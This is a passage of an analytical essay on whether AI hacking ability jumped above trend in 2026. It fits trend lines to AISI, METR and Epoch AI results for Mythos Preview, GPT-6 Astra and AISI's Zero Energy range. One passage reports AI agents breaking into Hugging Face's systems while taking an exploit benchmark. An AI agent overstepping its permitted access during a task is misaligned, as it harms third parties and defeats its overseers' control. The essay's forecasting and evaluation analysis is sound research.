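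If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, a small gain in underlying ability could move a model across it and look like a sudden jump. AISI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 would be in the middle of that stretch. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on hacking tasks, which might have a flat stretch somewhere else or none at all.

### How uncertain the slope is

Each trend line is based on a small number of models. Peters used seven, two of which he assumed scored zero on every puzzle. His exponential curve explained 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the models' horizons, but a high figure is unsurprising for a few points that mostly rise over time.

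AISI tested how much the trend line's slope depends on individual models by refitting the line with each model left out in turn. The doubling time for the models before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 7.6-fold at the faster rate and 5.3-fold at the slower one, so no single model is responsible for the trend. The check can't detect errors that all the models share, such as bad time estimates for the long tasks. It also doesn't test the effect of the start date, which AISI kept fixed.

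The choice of start date makes a larger difference. Lyptus's doubling time falls from 9.8 to 5.7 months when the trend line starts in 2024. For software, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 197 days over the whole period and 131 days from 2023 onwards. The choice of tasks also matters. METR's previous task collection gave 165 days from 2023 onwards, although its whole-period figure was almost the same.

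The change in AISI's estimate from eight months to 4.7 months is hard to interpret. AISI describes it as an acceleration, and the later estimate does include newer models. But the later estimate also uses data starting in late 2024, and AISI did not state the start date for the earlier one, so some of the difference could come from fitting a different period.

Reasoning models changed how developers built AI, which is an independent reason to start a trend line in late 2024. A start date chosen only because the points look steeper after it would deserve much less trust. On Epoch AI's index of general AI capability, which isn't specific to hacking, the best models have advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, over about the same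 period as its own estimate of 4.7 months.

Even with the start date settled, a few data points may not show whether the trend is exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several curves to METR's data and finds that the data can't distinguish between them. As with the Royal Navy's ships, whether the next model counts as early may depend on which curve the forecaster fits.

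### How the Cyber-ECI combines benchmarks

A time horizon requires a human time for every task, and many benchmarks don't have one. Epoch AI's index needs only the models' scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method for AI in general, using this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steep when its tasks are all about equally hard. A model should score 50% when C equals D. The formula has the same form as the time-horizon curve, but D comes from fitting the formula to models' scores instead of from the time humans take on the tasks.

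On the general index, the leading models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year. The table shows how that gain would change scores on three hypothetical benchmarks, each with a slope of 3.

| Benchmark | Score with ability 2.00 | Score with ability 2.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 0) | 99.8% | 99.95% |
| Medium (difficulty 2) | 50% | 84% |
| Hard (difficulty 3) | 5% | 21% |

One year of progress looks negligible on the first benchmark and very large on the second. Even if the easy benchmark is useless by then, the index is meant to recover the same 0.55 units of progress from either of the other two.

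The computer adjusts the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This works only if benchmarks share some models. If one model took benchmarks A and B and another took B and C, their scores on B connect A with C. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one easy benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1.

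Ability on this index predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation. Linear growth on the index therefore corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons, and a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of about four months.

For the Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI applied a modified version of the method to hacking benchmarks. It took many of the scores from developers' system cards, public leaderboards and AISI's published charts. It also adjusted for faulty tasks. For instance, about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so Epoch AI treats a score of 95% as full marks. It then fitted a straight line to the index from early 2025 onwards. A model's lead in years is its distance above that line divided by the line's yearly slope, much as in AI Impacts' formula for a linear trend.

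The index uses more evidence than any single test, but it combines scores measured in different ways. Some are success rates for a single attempt, while a model passes one of OpenAI's cyber ranges if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The difficulty setting can account for this difference as long as all models on a benchmark are tested the same way. OpenAI changed the set-up of its capture-the-flag test between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI entered the old and new results separately.

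How tasks are grouped into benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues warn that splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight, and the Cyber-ECI counts AISI's four grades of puzzle as four benchmarks. Another of its benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, tests defence by having the model write rules for detecting attacks. Skill at exploits and skill at detection probably don't always improve together, and a single ability score can't show when a model has improved at only the first.

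Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, which few models have scored well on. The first model to do well on a new benchmark may therefore be rated too highly until results from other models improve the difficulty estimate. This makes a jump that appears mainly on new benchmarks less certain than one that also appears on established ones.

The index is not fully independent of the time-horizon studies. It includes Cybench, CyberGym and CVE-Bench, which Lyptus also used, and it takes its scores on two other benchmarks from Lyptus's runs. If a model is above trend on both measures, that is somewhat weaker confirmation than two separate experiments would provide.

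### Testing for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their index could be used to detect a lasting acceleration. They simulated AI ability that starts improving twice as fast at a certain date, generated benchmark scores for the simulated models, and gave the method only those scores. The method fits two connected straight lines, estimates the date where they meet, and reports an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

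The method detected the change within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. It took longer when only a quarter of the models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

The method's weakness is its rate of false alarms, which averaged 38% in simulations without any acceleration and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

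The method estimated that progress in real models sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the threshold for an alarm. The result is consistent with METR's finding that time horizons on software tasks may have begun to grow faster in 2024, although both analyses cover many of the same models.

The method looks only for a change in slope, so a one-off jump by the newest model could also set off the alarm.

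## The jumps of 2026 measured against the trend lines

Three sets of results prompted talk of a jump in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview's in April, GPT-6 Astra's in September, and those from AISI's Zero Energy test in December. Where an earlier trend exists, the results were months ahead of it, so none of them is a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, which requires a lead of ten years. That threshold is too high to be informative here, because a model ten years ahead of trend on AISI's time-horizon measure in April would have had to complete tasks that take a human expert about 16,000 working years. More useful questions are how far above trend each result was and whether later models kept up the faster pace.

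### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5) on its Cyber-ECI, an index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Both intervals exclude zero, so noise in the scores probably doesn't explain either lead. But the intervals overlap, so it is somewhat uncertain how much further ahead Mythos Preview was.

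Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is a set of 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and Mythos Preview exploited every one that Anthropic tested it on. ExploitGym and ExploitBench were new, and the index may overrate the first model to do well on a new benchmark. But Epoch AI had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed. Including it would probably have increased the lead.

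AISI's time horizons allow a separate check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and Mythos Preview came out about 6.3 months later. If Sonnet 4.5 was exactly on the trend line and horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, the leading model in early April should have had this horizon:

16 minutes × 2^(6.3 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 40 minutes

AISI measured performance far above that. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, within the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. A model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes would solve an eight-hour task about 25% of the time, assuming β, the steepness of its success curve, is 1. Its chance of solving six such tasks in a row would be about 1 in 4,000.

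Six tasks are too few to determine the true horizon. If it was eight hours, it was 12 times the projected figure, and Mythos Preview was about 17 months ahead of the trend. But a model with a three-hour horizon would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six, and would be about ten months ahead of the trend. These estimates use only the longest tasks and treat them as independent, so they are rougher than a fit to the whole collection.

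The size of the lead also depends on the baseline:

| Doubling time of the baseline | Projected 80% horizon in April 2026 | Lead if the true horizon was eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | 46 minutes | 14 months |
| 4.7 months | 40 minutes | 17 months |
| 5.0 months | 38 minutes | 18 months |
| 8 months | 28 minutes | 33 months |

The figures of 4.1 and 5.0 months are the extremes AISI got by leaving out one model at a time, and they barely change the lead. AISI's older estimate of eight months nearly doubles it. A forecaster who had not updated the trend since November 2025 would therefore have found Mythos Preview about twice as surprising as one who had.

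AISI's tasks also limit how large a lead it can measure. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so in April AISI could not measure a lead of more than about 20 months without extrapolating beyond its tasks. Allowing more tokens would not help, because AISI found that success rates without the token limit were too high for it to calculate horizons.

GPT-5.5 came close to the same result. Within the token limit, it solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Two models from different companies had solved nearly all of the test's tasks in the same spring. AISI wrote in May that it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster trend.

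The results on software tasks were also inconclusive. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's results shortened AISI's estimate of the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. One more model rarely changes a fitted slope much, so the small difference is compatible with a large jump.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions saved during training. Epoch AI found that the earlier one was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The later one, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, was much stronger. Some observers thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at results from the earlier checkpoint.

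The early comparison did look like a tie. According to gentic.news, AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its expert puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6%. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. AISI's later results separated the models more clearly:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
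| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Each model made only ten attempts at each task, so these differences could be due to chance. If two models were equally good at The Last Ones and together completed nine of 20 attempts, a given model would have about an 18% chance of getting at least six of the nine. Under the same assumption, a given model would have about an 11% chance of getting all three successes on Cooling Tower. The Cyber-ECI is a better basis for ranking the models because it draws on many more tasks.

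The gap between the checkpoints also complicates the trend line. AISI pointed out that its estimates of the leading capability can change with a later version of the same model. Trend lines plot each release as a single point, so when leads last only a few months, it matters which version testers had and when.

### Which models belong in the baseline

A separate argument about the trend line itself mainly concerned general capability, as measured by Epoch AI's general index and by Anthropic's version of it, which adds internal benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version, which is a lead of four months by AI Impacts' formula. Figures in Anthropic's system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, imply a lead of about five months.

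The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from other companies. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that Naam found Mythos Preview was above the trend for Anthropic's own models but was not an acceleration when he included OpenAI's. Earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's on this scale, and Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead.

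An invented example shows how both findings can be right. Suppose two companies' models each gain 10 points a year, but one company is always 8 points behind. The trailing company then releases a model 12 points above its own trend line, which puts it 4 points above its rival's. The model is more than 14 months early compared with the company's own trend, but only about five months early compared with the trend for the best model from either company. The difference of more than nine months is the time the company was behind its rival.

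Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. One reason for caution is that the two indices probably contain different kinds of task. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic work (tasks a model carries out alone over many steps), while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. A conversion that works for older models might therefore fail for a new one that improved mainly at coding. Todd also notes that an error in how Anthropic set its scale probably made the converted score slightly too high. Correcting it, he adds, would bring Mythos Preview even closer to the trend.

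A commenter on Todd's article pointed out that the two opposing charts used the same Anthropic scores, so the dispute was about how to interpret one set of measurements.

thezvi thought the comparison was meaningful but preferred to compare Claude models with each other. Previous Claude models seemed to have particular weaknesses on the index, and Mythos Preview presumably shared them. If it no longer trailed OpenAI's models despite those weaknesses, its underlying ability had probably improved by more than the all-company comparison suggested.

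The right baseline depends on what someone wants to forecast. A person estimating the ability of Anthropic's next model has good reason to look at Anthropic's previous ones. A hospital cares about the best model an attacker could use, so it should compare new models with the best earlier model from any company.

Catching up is a weak explanation for the jump in hacking capability. AISI fits its trend to the most capable models at each date, and Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI covers several companies' models. Mythos Preview was well above trend on both. The dispute over Naam's chart therefore gives much more reason to doubt a jump in general capability than one in exploit development.

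Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump on Anthropic's general index were chance, catching up, or an unusually large increase in training computation. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was roughly five times as large. A company can't repeat an increase like that every two months, so if extra computation caused the jump, it was probably a one-off. Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic's smaller class released days later, was within about a month of the old trend. That fits the same explanation, although Opus 4.7 came out too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its development.

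Others disputed that hacking ability had jumped at all. The writer Scott Alexander, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that the best scores on the Cybench puzzles had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and argued that a harsh enough test can make any steady progress look sudden. thezvi agreed this was possible but thought the harsh test was sometimes the one that mattered. He also thought Mythos Preview's underlying ability had improved by an unusually large amount.

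### GPT-6 Astra against its predecessors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the release, the security-testing company Irregular compared the two models. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the largest improvement was on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, real software and hardware. The model receives a goal that testers can verify, but nobody has planted a weakness for it to find. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

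| Irregular's difficulty grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The grades are predictions of difficulty, and below Elite they were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The table therefore doesn't show that difficulty rises steadily from grade to grade, or that Elite is just one step above Hard. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the improvement had a limit.

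The improvement varied widely across tests. The table below combines Irregular's results with those OpenAI published. The last column shows the factor by which the odds of success increased.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, new version with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11 times |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 times |
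| CyScenarioBench (long attacks with many stages) | 27% | 59% | 3.9 times |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 3.5 times |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 times |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 51% | 52% | 1.0 times |

The original ExploitBench is missing because GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, which makes the odds infinite. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI built the new version from recent flaws because it worried that models had seen the older ones during training, and both models scored far lower on it. Part of that drop may come from scoring, since the original benchmark gives marks for partial progress and OpenAI describes the new results in terms of running code. Prior exposure could also explain some of the drop, in which case older exploit benchmarks have overstated how well models handle flaws they have never seen.

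Evasion is the clearest exception to the general improvement. In Irregular's short, self-contained challenges, GPT-6 Astra reached a 100% success rate in both network attacks and exploit work but was almost no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion. This matters because an intruder who sets off alarms may not stay in the network long.

FrontierCyber has no published trend to compare these results with, because Irregular reported scores for only two models. CyScenarioBench has a slightly longer record. Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview in April and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, in June. Epoch AI also confirmed with Irregular that results from different companies were comparable.

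GPT-5.6 Sol's 27% was therefore below the best score at the time. GPT-6 Astra's odds were 3.9 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but 2.5 times those of Mythos 5. Observers disagreed over the same choice of baseline in April, although this time OpenAI had been behind.

Those scores are just enough to apply AI Impacts' formula. The log-odds of success rose by 0.34 between April and June, or about 0.16 a month. They then rose by 0.91 over the 2.8 months to GPT-6 Astra's release:

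months early = 0.91 ÷ 0.16 − 2.8 ≈ 3

This estimate is weak because CyScenarioBench appears to have only ten scenarios, and the gap between the two earlier scores could easily be partly chance. GPT-6 Astra would have been more than eight months early if the true improvement from April to June had been half as large, and almost exactly on time if it had been twice as large.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

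OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, raised the possibility that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that it had, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI released the model publicly two days later.

One of OpenAI's two stated reasons for slowing development that summer was the possible "Critical" rating. In August, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

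The other was an incident in which AI agents using earlier models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking the ExploitGym test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted one on 28 August. At the start of September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

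These delays affect the measured size of a jump, because a trend line usually dates a model by its release. If OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, its estimated lead on CyScenarioBench would have been nearly four months instead of about three. Three weeks is a sizeable part of a lead that short, though it would make no difference when measuring the jump from a pyramid or a steamship.

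The evidence for the rating includes tests led by human experts as well as benchmark scores. OpenAI reports that in these tests GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack also got past the sandbox, the barrier that Anthropic had left out of its Firefox test.

Irregular was more cautious. It found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was not capable of successfully attacking fully hardened targets. The two accounts are difficult to reconcile without knowing which protections each tester left on. In one of Irregular's examples, the model exploited a new flaw in a common browser, but with the sandbox turned off. "Hardened" can mean anything from a standard, fully updated browser to a system with several extra layers of defence.

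OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "a significant step up in cyber capabilities". Astra's rating is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that alone doesn't show how large the step was, because models just below and just above the "Critical" threshold could be almost equally capable. Sol's much lower scores are better evidence of a large improvement.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the range that AISI described in December, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately included a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that with Zero Energy, AISI wanted to know whether models could find a way through a network with no planted route.

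| Model | Released | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failure doesn't prove it lacked the ability.

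Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users of the public versions would not get the same results. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Zorz adds that AISI switched off some Windows protections that were incompatible with the simulation, and that the systems lacked the latest patches.

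A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI judged that they were effectively starting inside a partly compromised network. The results are therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

The error matters less for the comparison between models. If all three had the same extra access, that access alone can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded every time. AISI thought the Astra models' approach was new. It observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

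The range may have been harder because the models had no internet access and the small network lacked the cloud services, ordinary users and neglected old equipment that can give an attacker a way in. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the results a floor on the models' abilities, since the models might do better with bigger budgets or improved supporting software.

### Why Zero Energy has no trend line

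AI Impacts' formula requires a past rate of progress, which can't be calculated for the Zero Energy range because it has no results for models released before July. AISI also couldn't say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so it can't extend the older range's results to Zero Energy.

Testing older models now would be of limited help. Testing Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 might show that someone could have solved the range before September, and AISI intends to test other companies' models. But if every older model scores zero, the record will show a flat line followed by a leap, however steadily the models' abilities were improving. Testers can count the steps a model completes along a planted route, but partial progress is harder to credit on a range without one.

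Even the apparent leap from 0% to 100% is uncertain. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, a true success rate of 22% would have given it about a 5% chance of failing them all. The real change might therefore have been from 22% to 78%, which multiplies the odds of success by about 12, or it might have been much larger.

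Time and cost per success are more useful measures now that the success rate has reached its maximum. GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time than GPT-6 Astra and cost 61% less, and the models came out only two and a half months apart. Two models can't establish a trend, but a third would allow a first test of whether progress on this range is speeding up. Time may be the better measure because cost also depends on what a company charges.

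AISI's surprise is another kind of evidence. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI knows both the range and the earlier models well, so its expectation deserves some weight. But it is an informal judgment about a single test, and nobody can convert it into months without knowing when AISI expected a model to succeed.

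### A single jump or a faster trend

If Mythos Preview marked the start of an acceleration rather than a one-off jump, later models should have extended its lead over the old trend. In April that lead was 7 months, so the old trend would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until November. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September and scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, against 29% for Mythos Preview. The best model was therefore probably still above the old trend five months after the first jump. The lead had grown only if GPT-6 Astra's advantage over Mythos Preview equalled more than five months of progress at the old pace.

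The published scores can't settle that. The log-odds of success on CyScenarioBench rose by 1.25 between the two models. How many months of progress that represents depends on the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with underlying ability. Suppose hacking ability improves by 0.55 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for AI in general. With a slope of 3, the gain is worth about nine months, which would mean that the lead had grown. With a slope of 6, it is worth about four and a half months, and the lead would have shrunk slightly. Epoch AI's June index came too early to include GPT-6 Astra.

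AISI's forecasting record is indirect evidence of an acceleration. Thesis9 reports that the institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. If the trend had been correct and the errors random, some models would have fallen short of the forecasts. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the assumed rate was too slow. However, a few separate jumps close together could produce the same pattern, especially if different companies made them for different reasons.

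Hacking may also be among the skills that improve fastest, because many hacking tasks have results that are easy to check, such as whether a program crashes or a model retrieves the flag. Epoch AI warned that the general acceleration since the reasoning models of 2024 might be weaker for tasks with answers that are harder to check. But that acceleration began before most of the data in the current hacking trends, so it can't by itself explain why the models of 2026 rose above those trends.

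An acceleration during 2026 seems somewhat more likely than a single jump in April, mainly because the leading models were still making large gains in September. This conclusion is tentative because no published trend line includes both Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. AISI could test it by running both models, with the same token limit, on tasks that take experts several days.

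## What cyber benchmarks leave out

The leads of 2026 are differences between test scores, and a test can exaggerate a jump, hide it, or make it appear earlier or later than it happened. Because these errors don't all bias results in the same direction, a forecaster can't correct for them by discounting every result by a fixed amount.

### Ceilings and faulty tasks

A saturated test hides further jumps in capability until someone builds a harder test, so forecasters who rely on old tests will see too few jumps. They may see too many if they rely on the first results from a new test, because the progress of several earlier models can show up all at once.

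A ceiling below 100% also makes gains near it look smaller than they are. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were 1.7 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but even a perfect model could exploit only about 65% of the flaws. If only those flaws are counted, Astra scored 65% and Sol 47%, and Astra's odds were 2.1 times Sol's. The exact ceiling makes little difference to the Cyber-ECI, since Epoch AI got similar results in June with any ceiling of 50% or more.

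CyberGym scores are harder to correct. Epoch AI treats 95% as a perfect score but suspects that this is still too high and that the benchmark is essentially saturated. The instructions don't make it very clear that a crash counts only if the model uses the flaw described. Anthropic found that leading models crash the program at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts, so some of the recorded failures are crashes that a model caused through a different flaw.

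### Old flaws and new ones

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on the version that OpenAI built from flaws from June to August 2026. One possible reason is that the model's training data covered the older flaws. After a flaw becomes public, people often write about how it works and sometimes publish an exploit. A model trained on this material may be partly recalling the answer.

The new tasks may also be harder. The original benchmark has 41 flaws that people knew or strongly suspected would let an attacker run code. The new one has 20 serious flaws from 13 Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of them may not allow this. If five of the 20 can't be exploited this way, GPT-6 Astra scored about half of the possible maximum. About 12 would have to be unexploitable to explain the whole drop.

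Partial credit may explain some of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop but not GPT-6 Astra's, because Astra's perfect score required fully exploiting every flaw. But Astra also found and used two flaws during the new test that nobody had reported, so it wasn't simply reciting exploits.

Exposure and difficulty probably both contributed, and the published scores don't show how much each did. A tester could learn more by running both versions on models whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. Those models can't have seen the answers, so any drop between the two versions would come from difficulty. A larger drop among newer models would point to exposure. This works only if the older models can score above zero on the new version.

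Training on benchmark answers exaggerates a jump only if the newer model has seen more of them than its predecessor, which is likely when its training data is more recent. Testing on new flaws avoids this for a few months, until they enter the next models' training data. But each new set differs in difficulty, so its scores can't simply extend the old trend line. Small sets also give imprecise results. If each of the 20 flaws counts as one success or failure, a score of 39% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

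### More effort from the same model

Testers can also change a score without changing the model. The table shows four cases.

| Model and test | With less effort | With more effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% time horizon | 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | 10.5 hours (10 million tokens) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, steps completed in The Last Ones | 9.8 (10 million tokens) | about 16 (100 million tokens) |
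| GPT-5.6 Sol, new ExploitBench | 5.5% (limit of 300 turns) | 11.5% (fewer limits) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% (one attempt) | 68.7% (up to four attempts) |

The first result, from Lyptus Research as reported by The Decoder, equals 1.8 doublings of the time horizon. At Lyptus's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, a change of budget alone could create an apparent lead of ten months, longer than the seven-month lead Epoch AI found for Mythos Preview. Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt.

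The second row compares the effect of a larger token budget with the effect of better models. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in The Last Ones rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, in August 2024, to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, or about 0.45 steps a month. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times the budget added about six more steps, equal to a little over a year of progress at that rate. AISI found that scores rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of leveling off. The extra tokens required money but no technical skill from the person running the model.

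Keeping the budget fixed, as AISI does for its time horizons, prevents false jumps but can hide real ones. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so a model that has become much better at long attacks may show little of that improvement if the tester stops it early.

A fixed limit can also exaggerate a jump if it holds back the older model more than the newer one. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the new ExploitBench as an artifact of the 300-turn limit, which ordinary customers don't face. GPT-6 Astra used far fewer tokens, so it may have hit the limit less often. Astra's odds of success were 11 times Sol's using the 5.5% score, but only about five times using a Sol score of 11.5%, so the limit accounted for more than half of the apparent increase.

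Extra attempts are another form of effort, and they can affect two models differently. If GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on SRE-Bench had been independent and the tasks equally hard, four attempts would have raised its success rate from 56% to 96%. It rose only to 69%, which suggests that the model kept failing the same tasks. With four attempts, GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 88% to 99.2%. Its odds of success were therefore about 6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's with one attempt and more than 50 times with four, though the second ratio is very sensitive to results on a handful of tasks.

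A model's offensive capability also depends on the software around it, which gives it tools, stores its notes and controls when it can try again. AISI deliberately uses a simple version of this software, which lowers scores but keeps them comparable. Attackers have no reason to do the same. Someone could release better software at any time and cause a real jump in what attackers can do, but a trend line that plots models by release date would not show it.

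Scores for old models can change after publication. Anthropic originally reported CyberGym scores of 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index uses 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in Anthropic's system card for a later model. That revision alone lowers the ratio of Mythos Preview's odds of success to Opus 4.6's from 2.4 to 1.7.

### The missing test for finding flaws

Most hacking benchmarks give the model a known flaw or plant one for it to find. When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June, the closest thing to an unsaturated test of discovery was a private Anthropic benchmark based on open-source software. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 61.5% of its trials, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Mythos 5 in 80%. But this benchmark and SCONE-Bench, which Mythos Preview has already saturated, also give credit for exploiting the flaw, so they don't measure discovery alone. Neither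 does FrontierCyber, which gives credit for reaching a goal.

A jump in discovery could therefore happen without appearing on any benchmark. The best alternative is to count the flaws that people find in real software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws (rated "high" or "critical") across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software.

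Higher spending could explain much of the rise. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on searching and finds ten serious flaws. If it then spends $36,000 a month and finds 36, its tools may be no better, though they have probably improved somewhat, because the easiest flaws usually go first and later ones should cost more to find. To separate the effect of spending from that of better tools, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

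Some evidence suggests that earlier models could have found many of the flaws Anthropic showcased. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models recognised several of them, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program, which weakens this evidence. By contrast, Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks both received free credits from Anthropic, so they aren't neutral.

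The timing is also uncertain. Anthropic points out that researchers usually wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch is available, so the public record lags behind what models can do. Some of the flaws recorded in April may have been found before Glasswing's partners had the model, although a company repairing its own software needn't wait so long. A jump in discovery would appear late in the public record and be spread over several months, making it look more gradual than it was.

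### The curl scans

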